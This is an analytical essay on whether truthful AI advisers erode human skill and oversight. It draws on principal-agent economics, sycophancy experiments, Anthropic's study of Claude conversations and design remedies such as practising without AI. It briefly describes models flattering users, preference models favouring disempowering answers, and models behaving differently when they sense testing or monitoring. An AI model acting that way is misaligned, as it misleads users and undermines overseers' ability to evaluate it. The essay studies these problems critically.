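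Liability needs rules about who is responsible. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) thinks a good starting point is the economics of delegation and the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Courts already decide who pays when an employee harms a customer. But liability works best when someone can show that the advice caused the harm, and a town may never learn how it would have done under its old loan.

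Ross points out that people came to trust credentials such as licences by seeing them work over a long history, whereas opaque AI has a short and mixed record. Ross raises the possibility of measuring an AI's history in epochs, or complete passes through its training data, instead of years. Epochs are a poor substitute because they measure how much training a system has had, not how its advice turned out.

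Koppl argues in *Expert Failure* that experts often have monopoly power, either because licensing keeps rivals out or because they work for a government that shields them from the consequences of their decisions. He wants experts to have rivals who can disagree with them, and newcomers to be free to enter. In *Public health and expert failure* (2021), he adds that advice is more likely to be bad when it comes from only one or a few disciplines. Wagner (2019), discussing *Expert Failure*, describes a conundrum in which people can't do without experts, but those experts can use their expertise for their own benefit.

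Competition is a weaker safeguard when clients can't tell good advice from bad. In 1910, the educator Abraham Flexner reported that many of the 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada were dreadful, though patients had kept going to their graduates. Stricter standards helped close more than half of the schools over the next 25 years. They also did the kind of harm Koppl worries about, since five of the seven schools that trained Black doctors closed. Towns choosing an AI adviser may need both a body that sets minimum standards and several suppliers that meet them.

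### Whether smarter advisers are harder to control

Robin Hanson uses economics to argue that the burden of proof is on people who think AI is different. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* discusses principal-agent problems, which arise when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose knowledge and actions are partly hidden. Hanson has found nothing in the large literature on these problems to suggest that smarter agents are worse for their principals, other things being equal. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find that the principal's losses are limited. He suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch would probably do better with more capable advisers.

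Hanson's argument is a good reply to the claim that superior intelligence alone makes an adviser dangerous. But he also lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, and several could apply to AI. These include noisy outcomes, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. A refinancing decision has a noisy outcome, a town may have few alternatives to its adviser, and copies of one model might coordinate more easily than a thousand accountants. Hidden information is also on his list, and truthful AI would help with that if it also volunteered what its users needed to know.

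*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a reply to Hanson written with Tom Davidson, concludes that the literature neither refutes the worry about AI nor tells us much about it. Principal-agent models are sensitive to their assumptions, and most assume that someone can enforce contracts. They also measure what an agent gains from its task, not what it later does with the wealth and influence it gained. People could become richer and still lose much of their share of influence over the future, the loss that the acceleration argument is about.

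*And the AI would have got away with it too, if* suggests testing Hanson's example by asking whether advisers deposed child monarchs more often than adult ones. If they didn't, that would be some evidence that a wide gap in ability does little harm. But the test would be an imperfect guide to AI, because child monarchs grow up and can then dismiss their advisers, while the gap between people and AI may keep widening.

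### When nobody can understand the expert

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues against the third premise. He thinks people can justifiably rely on experts if someone in society understands each part of the relevant knowledge, and if institutions can evaluate experts' performance, detect serious failures and impose consequences. He fears that nobody may understand how an AI system reaches its decisions, while the system has learned a great deal about how people behave. He calls this "asymmetric understanding".

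Brunnermeier's main example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake and saw its value only later. Brunnermeier recognises that the asymmetry disappeared once they understood it. If people always caught up so quickly, they could supervise AI much as they supervise human specialists. But Go players knew who won, and many decisions in finance have no such clear result.

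He also discusses aspirin, which went on sale in 1899, although scientists didn't explain how it works until 1971. People had good reason to rely on it in the meantime because its effects were stable and measurable, and a drug doesn't adapt its behaviour or fabricate evidence about itself. An honest AI wouldn't fabricate evidence about itself either, but its developer could still change it, and its effects might be hard to measure.

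Brunnermeier presents this adverse scenario as speculative and expects AI's benefits to finance to outweigh its risks. The scenario is less convincing for an AI adviser that recommends ordinary loans and can show its calculations than for a trading system that has invented its own strategy.

### Breadth, speed and the number of suppliers

Even if people can understand an AI's advice, the AI may cover more subjects than a human expert does. Doctors have authority only in medicine. Lawyers, judges and journalists were able to challenge them over consent because they had learned their own trades elsewhere. If a town's treasurer, lawyer and local reporter all consult the same AI, they may no longer bring separate knowledge to a problem. This extends Koppl's concern about advice from a single discipline, since a single system could now supply the advice of every discipline.

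AI may also change faster than institutions can respond. The Schloendorff and Canterbury rulings were 58 years apart. By the time a court has ruled on one model's advice, the developer may have replaced that model several times. Speed can also help, because a developer can correct every copy of a model at once, whereas persuading doctors to tell patients they had cancer took many years.

Having few suppliers makes it harder to punish any of them. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large firms audited most big American companies. When prosecutors found in 2005 that one of them, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters, they made it pay $456 million but deferred prosecution, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing four firms to three. A regulator would face the same difficulty if thousands of towns relied on one AI adviser, because withdrawing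 its licence would leave them all without an adviser.

Experts have a personal stake in society that AI lacks. A town treasurer may pay the taxes she recommends, and a health official's children catch the same diseases as everyone else's. Experts still aren't selfless, and they often belong to a class that escapes the worst effects of its advice. Weber argued that businesses knew their own fields better than officials did, because a miscalculation could ruin a business, while officials lost nothing by theirs. By his reasoning, the developer of an AI adviser should lose money when the advice is bad.

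### Who could take over

The most important difference is probably whether other people could do the experts' work. In August 1981, most American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. The government could refuse to give in because supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who hadn't joined the strike kept a reduced schedule running, though rebuilding the workforce took years.

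Such a reserve was never complete. Weber thought that if a bureaucracy stopped working, chaos would follow, and that people outside it would struggle to improvise a replacement. But he noted that monarchs could easily replace inconvenient officials because others were waiting for promotion. As long as the experts are people, their work usually trains their successors. Juniors draft contracts and prepare accounts, and later supervise others doing the same work.

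AI could break this link by doing the juniors' work. In the Journal of Expertise, Rousse and Scapini ask how new experts will develop if AI removes the work that used to build people's intuition. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues that handing skilled tasks to AI undermines institutions' accumulated expertise. Both are arguments about what could happen, and the studies of learners described earlier support them only indirectly. The danger is greatest if people stop training because the AI is good. Human experts normally stay in practice because people defer to them, so if people defer to AI instead, there may be nobody left in practice.

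Brunnermeier recommends separating some financial markets so that a human fallback survives. A group of towns could similarly pay for a few treasurers who work without AI. This would be wasteful in ordinary years, but it would let the towns dismiss their adviser.

### Where AI could be easier to check

A second opinion from a human expert is often expensive, while one from another AI may cost almost nothing. In the earlier example, where an error costs the town 100, the treasurer's own checks were worthwhile only if the adviser was wrong more than 6.25 percent of the time. Suppose asking a second AI costs 0.1, including the average cost of settling disagreements, and exposes 40 percent of errors. Asking it would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.1 / (0.4 × 100), or 0.25 percent. If it exposed only 10 percent of errors because the two systems shared the rest, the break-even rate would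 still be only 1 percent.

Ross thinks the best way to show that an opaque system is trustworthy may be to build several systems with different designs and training data and see whether they agree. Somebody still has to settle the disagreements, so the treasurer could send those few cases to a human auditor, who would also get some practice.

Testing AI also takes inspectors less work than testing people. If they check 300 typical answers and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate on such answers is below about 1 percent. One sample covers every town that uses the same version in the same way. To learn as much about 1,000 human treasurers, they would need to check 300 answers from each, or 300,000 in all. However, a sample of typical answers won't reveal a very rare but ruinous mistake. Inspectors must also test again when the developer changes the model.

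Honesty is also easier to test in AI than in human experts. Researchers can put an AI through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail each time, and the MASK benchmark described earlier works on a similar principle. If they put a financial adviser through the same meeting twice, once with a commission at stake and once without, they couldn't be sure that she had forgotten the first meeting.

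Human experts behave better when they know an inspector is watching. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which some AI models also changed their behaviour when they had cues that someone was testing or monitoring them. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. Inspectors could reduce this problem by drawing their questions from real work, such as the treasurer's old bond offers, and sending them through the same system the towns use every day.

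## Whether flattering or deceptive AI creates more dependence

Truthful AI could make people more dependent than having no AI would, but less dependent than flattering AI would. In experiments, people trusted an AI more and were more willing to use it again after it flattered them, so flattery can also lead people to rely on AI. Nobody seems to have followed users of both kinds of AI long enough to learn which makes people more dependent. Users may stop trusting a flattering AI if they notice the flattery, and a truthful AI wouldn't lose their trust that way.

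### How flattery affects trust

Most earlier research on sycophancy tested whether AI agrees with false factual claims. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) studied a broader kind of sycophancy, in which the AI approves of the user's actions. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters them while disagreeing with them.

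The researchers tested 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47 percent of actions involving things like deception or forgery. These last three figures for the models average about 49, so the overall 49 percent is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. If so, the models affirmed about 87 percent of the actions in the general requests.

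That rate leaves out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For a typical model, it covers only 885 of the 3,027 general requests, so the models flattered people in a smaller share of their advice overall.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI in a live chat. People who got flattering replies in the chat rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than those who got disapproving ones, and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

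People also preferred the flattering AI. They rated its competence 6 to 8 percent higher and its integrity 6 to 9 percent higher, and were 13 percent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Participants often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only repeating their own view.

In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed human more, but flattery influenced their judgment about equally in both cases. A warm, human-like tone didn't significantly change that influence. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, however, people agreed more with a warm chatbot when it was wrong.

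These experiments compared flattering AI with AI that disapproved of what people had done, rather than with AI that gave neutral advice. Some people may have trusted the disapproving AI less because they disliked the criticism. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so the disapproving AI may have criticised people who were in the right. The experiments therefore show the effects of approval and disapproval more clearly than the effects of truth and falsehood.

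They also measured what people said they would do after one conversation. People may be willing to return to an adviser they could manage without. The treasurer might enjoy hearing that her draft budget is excellent and go back for more praise, but still be able to write the budget herself.

### What people ask of Claude

*Who's in Charge?* examines ordinary use instead of an experiment. Its four authors, two of whom work at Anthropic, used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They consider someone disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

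A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the AI could distort | Example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a user's theory about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
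| Value judgments | It tells a user whether they are a good person | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | It writes the messages a user sends to a partner | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

False beliefs were the most common severe problem, and they usually came from flattering agreement, less often from fabrication. But an AI can write people's messages or tell them what to value without saying anything false. At the moderate level, people handed over their actions more than twice as often as the AI distorted their beliefs. This supports the view that people can give up decisions without being deceived, though the study doesn't show that the AI was truthful in those conversations.

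The risk was highest on personal subjects. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one of the three categories, compared with roughly 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and less than 1 percent for software. In Anthropic's chart, the figure is nearer 9.5 percent for relationships and about 1 percent for business and finance, the subject closest to the treasurer's work.

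People like the treasurer may still be at risk despite the low figure for finance. The researchers first filtered out purely technical conversations, and they count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values. For example, they don't count someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. If the treasurer's adviser gave her accurate forecasts and she used them to pursue her own goals, her conversations would look harmless even if she could no longer forecast herself.

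The study has a separate category for reliance and dependency, and about one conversation in 2,500 was severe in that category. But the researchers could detect dependence only if it showed in the conversation, for example when someone wrote that they couldn't get through the day without the AI. The treasurer would have no reason to tell her adviser that she depended on it, and she might not know until the service went down.

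### How users rated these conversations

In a separate collection of conversations that Claude's users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. A developer that trained its AI to earn good ratings could therefore make it more disempowering without intending to. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. The program sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

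Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values because of the AI's advice or value judgments. They stayed high when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. So people seem to notice when an AI's advice goes badly but not when it misleads them.

The pattern is partly circular, though, because the researchers often identified the first group by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition", and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. They identified the second group partly by expressions of satisfaction, such as "you've opened my eyes". The ratings still matter for dependence, because people who are happy with the source of a false belief have little reason to stop using it.

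### Whether the problem is growing

Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude's users may have changed, or people may have become more comfortable asking about personal matters.

The rise could also come from how the researchers collected the conversations. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 10 disempowering ones and 500 complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 10 conversations will make up 1.3 percent of the total instead of 1 percent.

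Anthropic says that sycophantic behaviour declined from one generation of models to the next. If that decline and the rise in disempowerment potential are both real, something other than flattery probably caused the rise. People may have trusted the AI more as it improved, which would fit the acceleration argument, but the data can't distinguish this explanation from the others.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in what research on Claude finds, and outsiders can't check the results because they can't read the conversations. Anthropic also used its own models to classify the conversations. More than 95 percent of the classifications were within one level of severity of human ratings, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts a "severe" rating as a match for a "moderate" one. Severe cases are so rare that even small errors matter. If the AI wrongly marked one conversation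 in 2,000 as a severe distortion of beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe cases it found.

Anthropic published results that reflect badly on its own product, which gives some reason to trust the company. It also acknowledges that the findings may not apply to other chatbots, and recommends interviews and randomised trials to find out what happens to users afterwards.

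### Four kinds of adviser

An AI can be truthful or untruthful, and its developer may or may not design either kind to hold people's attention. The table gives an example of each combination and the closest evidence about it.

| Adviser | What it might do for the treasurer | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful, not built to hold attention | Gives an accurate forecast and stops | People did worse alone after an AI had given them correct answers, but the tests covered a month at most |
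| Truthful, built to hold attention | Gives an accurate forecast, then sends her true but unnecessary alerts every morning | No experiments, only theory |
| Untruthful, not built to hold attention | Gives a wrong forecast and stops | People often followed wrong answers, but trusted a consistently wrong AI much less once they got feedback |
| Untruthful, built to hold attention | Praises every draft budget and encourages her to come back | People trusted a flattering AI more and said they would return |

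The evidence for the last row is indirect, because Cheng and colleagues didn't test an AI designed to hold attention. Their flattering AI affirmed people about as often as ordinary commercial products do. They suggest that these products became flattering because developers train them to satisfy users immediately. Flattery can therefore keep people coming back even if nobody intended it to.

The second row may be the most important gap. In Oberman's model, an adviser can gain from building reliance, and it could do so with true statements. The treasurer's adviser might keep mentioning a real but minor risk that only it was monitoring. A standard that covered only truthfulness would allow this, and it would also allow some flattery, since "You've put a lot of work into this budget" may be true.

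These studies measured different things, so their results can't rank the four advisers. To rank them, researchers would need to randomly assign people to one of the four for several months, record how often they used it, and then test them without it. The two truthful advisers should give identical answers, so that any difference in their users' results comes from the design features that hold attention.

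### What happens when people find out

Flattery might create more reliance at first but lose it later. Suppose 80 out of 100 treasurers come to rely on a flattering adviser, compared with 50 out of 100 on a truthful one. If 2 percent of the flattering adviser's remaining users discover the flattery each month and stop relying on it, 49 will be left after two years and 39 after three. If only 0.5 percent do, 67 will be left after three years. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether flattery creates more reliance over time depends heavily on how often people discover it.

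People may seldom discover that an AI has flattered or deceived them. A wrong tax forecast becomes obvious when the year's receipts arrive, but no later event proves that a budget didn't deserve its praise. The participants who called a flattering AI objective couldn't discover their mistake from the conversation itself, and the users who believed an AI's false claims and kept rating it highly hadn't discovered theirs either.

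Finding out that an AI has been flattering someone also doesn't restore a skill they have lost. If the treasurer learned that her adviser had been flattering her, she would probably stop trusting it. But if she could no longer write a budget alone, she would have to find another adviser. She might choose one in a hurry, and could end up just as dependent on AI as before.

A truthful adviser gives her no such reason to stop relying on it. She could still notice the problem, for example during a power cut or when a councillor asks a question she can't answer. She could also ask the adviser whether she relied on it too much. A truthful adviser might tell her that she hadn't built a forecast in two years, while a flattering one would be more likely to reassure her.

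### The argument about complacency

In October 2021, soon after publishing their proposal, the main proponents of truthful AI took questions from readers in *AMA on Truthful AI* (Cotton-Barratt and Evans, 2021). One reader raised a version of this worry, asking how they would weigh the benefits of increased trust in AI against the costs.

The question seems to refer to an objection in the comments on a summary that Evans and colleagues posted online. The commenter expected AI trained to attract clicks to produce so much nonsense that only fools would trust it. People would trust AI more if official bodies certified it as truthful, the commenter argued, but those bodies might really be enforcing a party line. People would then believe AI that had learned to deceive them or to believe its own falsehoods.

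Evans replied that the reader was too confident people would learn to distrust AI. Systems that constantly say obviously false things aren't very useful, so developers already have a reason to make them fairly truthful on uncontroversial subjects. People might also find an AI's style convincing. Evans noted that human charlatans often say false things and still have devoted followers, and an AI could try far more ways of winning people over.

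One of Evans's co-authors also replied, agreeing that the danger was real. But the co-author was "a bit sceptical" of arguments that a problem shouldn't be fixed because fixing it would make people complacent. The co-author thought the burden of proof was on anyone making such an argument, and that it is usually better to fix the problem and then deal with the complacency too. The reader found the replies very helpful and said they now basically endorsed the project.

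The co-author's position is strong when the alternative is to leave AI less truthful. Defending that alternative requires showing that AI's mistakes keep people alert, and the evidence for this is poor. People followed an AI that was usually wrong about films, and students whose chatbot gave wrong answers about half the time learned less than students who had no chatbot. The flattery experiments also show that being less frank can make an AI more trusted.

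The advice to deal with complacency afterwards is less convincing, because some of the damage may be hard to undo. A town that has stopped checking its adviser's forecasts can start again next month if someone there still knows how, but it may need years if its last skilled treasurer has retired and it never trained another. This is a reason to work on complacency while making AI truthful, not to delay making it truthful.

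The commenter's objection also differs from the acceleration argument. It concerns AI that people wrongly believe to be truthful, so better certification could address it. The acceleration argument applies even if certification is accurate.

### Asking an AI about its plans

An honest AI could help people keep control because they could ask what it intended to do. Before a town let its AI adviser move money without approval, the council could ask whether the AI was trying to gain influence over the town's decisions, and how it would get around the town's safeguards if it were. Honest answers would let the council refuse permission or fix the safeguards first. The council could also use an honest AI to check the work of an AI it trusted less.

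AI gets much of its power from people who decide to give it access to money, computers and decisions. Its honest answers are most useful before they give it that access. Honesty might not help if an AI could already take whatever it wanted, because it would have no need to deceive anyone.

This use of AI depends on honesty in the strict sense. Outsiders can't easily check what an AI says about its plans, because what it actually plans is inside the AI. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that later standards might assess honesty as well as truthfulness.

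Gradual disempowerment might happen without a plan. An AI adviser could honestly say it had no wish to run the town while the council handed it one decision after another. The council would learn more by asking about effects, such as how many of last year's decisions followed the adviser's first recommendation, or which tasks nobody on the staff had done unaided since they bought it. The adviser would need good records as well as honesty to answer.

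Someone still has to ask these questions and act on the answers. The council would also need a reason beyond the adviser's word to believe a reassuring answer. Otherwise, it would be deferring to the AI about whether to defer to it. Independent tests of the AI's honesty could provide that reason.

### How honest current systems are

The published measurements are a poor guide to the leading systems of late 2026. Cheng and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, which newer ones have since overtaken, and the models in the MASK benchmark date from early 2025 or before. Anthropic said when it released its study of Claude conversations in January 2026 that sycophancy had declined but not disappeared. However, Anthropic was describing its own products, and a model that flatters people less could still be dishonest about its plans.

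## Ways to keep people able to judge AI advice

People can use truthful AI without becoming dependent on it. For example, a town that uses an accurate AI adviser can still have its treasurer form her own views, look at the evidence and practise without it. Experiments suggest that some measures like these help people reject wrong advice within a single session, but there is much less evidence on whether they preserve skill over years. They all take time that the adviser would otherwise save.

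### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In 75 percent of cases, a simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove.

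In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the other three, they chose first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
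| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64 percent of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 48 percent of the time with the other designs. Even with the other designs, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people with no AI.

The designs didn't raise overall accuracy, which suggests that they made people slightly worse at using correct advice. By a rough calculation from the published averages, accuracy on meals where the AI was right was 72 percent with immediate advice and 67 percent with the other designs. The gap could be due to chance. If it is real, the designs would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about one time in five. With a very accurate AI, deciding first would then be worthwhile only if it preserved people's skill or helped them catch rare, disastrous errors, and the experiment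 measured neither.

The three designs performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting 30 seconds. Later studies suggest that deciding first is often not enough. For example, when their agent favoured the other option, the analysts who used Claude Code often dropped a preference they had already stated.

People rated the designs that prompt thinking as more complex. They trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. The main evidence that users dislike such designs is a correlation, in which people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its AI was wrong.

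Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the share of meals where these people chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement rose from 2 to 11 percent. For everyone else it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, so the gap between them may be smaller than these figures suggest.

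A treasurer who had to finish her own forecast before seeing an AI adviser's would save little time. She could instead spend five minutes writing down a rough figure and her main reason for it. If she is still skilled enough, even a rough first opinion can help her decide which of the AI's answers to check.

### Showing the evidence

An adviser can also show the documents behind its answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people each assess eight factual claims with an AI that was wrong about half of them. They could open two source documents on the same screen with one click. Some people also got a written explanation of the AI's verdict or its uncertainty, while others saw only the verdict and a percentage for how certain the AI was. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

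All but three participants opened at least some of the evidence. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside websites, only 10 to 28 percent did so. Putting the documents on the same screen may matter a lot, although the tasks differed in other ways.

Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Among people without a written explanation, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who had one. But the explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. Overall, people used it 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong.

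Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. People had good reason to read them because the AI was wrong so often. They could also choose "more research" without having to do any, and they did so for about a quarter of the correct verdicts. In an office, that extra research would take up staff time.

People who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less (r = −0.29). If trust caused this, people would read less of the evidence as AI became more truthful, as in the second step of the acceleration argument. Warren and colleagues also report that people who trusted the AI more followed it more, but their separate figures for the three groups suggest the opposite, so that result needs checking.

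Displaying evidence doesn't protect people from selective evidence, since every line of the briefing for closing the library could have come with a genuine document. Another approach, called evaluative AI, presents the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. An adviser that knew about the $300,000 grant should then include it in the case for keeping the library. The treasurer would have more to read and would have to weigh the evidence herself, which is the part of the job she most needs to practise.

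### Practising without the AI

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned them that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand, and that continuous use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually in suitable conditions, such as when their workload was low.

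In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that they could still control the aircraft and read its instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The study was small and didn't follow the same pilots over time, but it suggests that pilots most need to practise thinking skills, which may fade sooner than physical ones.

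For the treasurer, this means practising judgment rather than spreadsheet formulas. Twice a year, she could forecast tax receipts alone, seal her forecast in an envelope, and use the adviser's for the budget. The town would still benefit from the more accurate forecast, and she could check her own against the year's receipts. She could also mark the dangerous clauses in an old bond contract before seeing the adviser's list.

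Practicing this way takes time but doesn't make the town's decisions any less accurate. Unlike a tutor that gives hints, the adviser doesn't have to hold anything back during ordinary work. Nobody knows how much practice would be enough, though. The Polish doctors regularly worked without AI, but that study can't show whether they did so often enough to maintain their skills.

### Planting errors

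Practice keeps people able to find mistakes, but they also have to be looking. Airport security systems test whether screeners are looking by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then telling the screener that the image was a test. This matters because people can miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed it 7 percent of the time when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did.

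A town could plant wrong figures in its adviser's reports in the same way, to measure how often the treasurer catches errors. This is hard to learn from real errors because nobody counts the ones that everyone misses. If she caught 30 out of 50 planted errors, her catch rate would be about 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or the test would be too easy.

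Bainbridge opposed artificial failures because operators would come to distrust the system. Suppose the adviser is wrong 1 percent of the time and the town plants errors in another 5 percent of its answers. The treasurer would see errors in about 6 percent of answers and might start rejecting correct ones. She would also spend time checking ordinary answers that don't need it, so it would make sense to plant errors only in high-stakes work such as bond contracts.

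Planting errors also conflicts with truthfulness, because the adviser knowingly reports a wrong figure. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave, doesn't count a false statement as dishonest if both sides know it isn't sincere, or if the user has asked Claude to lie to them. The treasurer could therefore ask Claude to include one wrong figure in every report. But the council couldn't have Claude do this without her knowledge, because Anthropic doesn't let businesses that deploy Claude instruct it to give users false information that could deceive them.

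Even if she agreed to the test, she wouldn't know which figure was false. A cleaner solution is for a separate program to alter copies of the adviser's reports and reveal the changes before she acts on the reports. The adviser would then say only true things. She still couldn't rely on any figure until the program revealed its changes, so the town would lose some of the convenience that makes truthful AI attractive. An auditor should also get a list of the planted errors in advance, so the developer can't pass off a real mistake as a test.

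### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it excessively when this isn't in their interest, and that acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking.

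Anthropic considers it healthy to rely on AI as people rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if their trust responds to how reliable the source is. This is a sensible standard, but it is hard to meet when people can't tell whether the advice was right.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's equivalent document, the Model Spec. OpenAI puts more emphasis on who gets to decide, and wants its models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users in a set order of authority rather than act on their own view of what is good for society. It commits to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", and its default rules tell models to be truthful and avoid sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance to the Spec against language that could encourage emotional reliance on the assistant.

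Either company's model would probably write the treasurer a finished budget if she asked for one, because she hasn't said she wants to stay in practice. Anthropic's approach gives its model more room to raise the subject. OpenAI's avoids having a company decide how much help is good for her, which also respects her autonomy.

These are statements of intent, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. The companies' own interests may also conflict with these intentions. An article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* criticises Anthropic for avoiding hard questions, such as what happens if Claude's loyalty to the company conflicts with its commitment to an environment where people can trust AI appropriately.

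### How models score

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models supported users' ability to shape their own lives. One AI model wrote 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours, and another scored the answers by deducting points for specific faults.

| What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respects an unusual value that the user has stated | 42.1% |
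| Corrects a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Leaves an important life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Helps a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Declines to become, for example, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall. They averaged 59.5 percent on leaving important decisions to users, compared with 26.1 percent for OpenAI's models. However, Anthropic's models scored lower than any other developer's on respecting unusual values. Newer models didn't always score higher. Several versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90 percent on declining personal and professional relationships, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7 percent.

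The newest models in the test date from 2025, so the scores don't describe current products. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as a leaderboard, because people disagree about what supporting someone's agency involves. For example, an AI that agreed to act as a town's financial adviser could lose points, although the town might have good reasons for wanting one.

The learning test also misses people like the treasurer, who ask only for answers and are gradually losing a skill. Its simulated students ask for guidance without the answer, so it measures only whether an AI respects a request to learn. Each test covers a single exchange, and none measures what happens to a real person afterwards.

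### Reliance that people would endorse

Anthropic's standard is whether people would endorse their reliance on AI on reflection. This lets people decide which skills matter to them, and it explains what is wrong with reliance that they slip into and later regret.

But the AI may influence the reflection. If the treasurer asks her adviser whether she relies on it too much, it chooses which considerations to mention, even if everything it says is true. She could then sincerely endorse her reliance for reasons she would never have thought of without the adviser, like the analysts who repeated their agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

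Her standards may also change as she loses skill. In her first year, she might have wanted to keep forecasting by hand. Three years later, she may be glad to have stopped, because forecasting feels slow and she no longer remembers what it taught her. It isn't obvious which opinion should count, since by then she has more experience of the adviser but can no longer do the work herself.

A fairer test would be to ask her before she starts relying on the adviser, and again after she has worked without it for a few weeks. By then she would know what she could still do without it, and some of the initial frustration would have passed. She should also hear from someone who hasn't used the adviser, such as a retired treasurer.

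Even then, her endorsement would settle only what is good for her. If the adviser fails and nobody can take over, the residents bear most of the loss, so the council has to decide how much of her skill the town needs to keep.

### Who has a reason to pay

Developers have little reason to slow their products down for everyone. People like quick answers, and a company that required users to make an estimate before seeing the AI's advice could lose customers to one that didn't. The treasurer has little reason to volunteer either, since she would do the extra work and other people would get most of the benefit.

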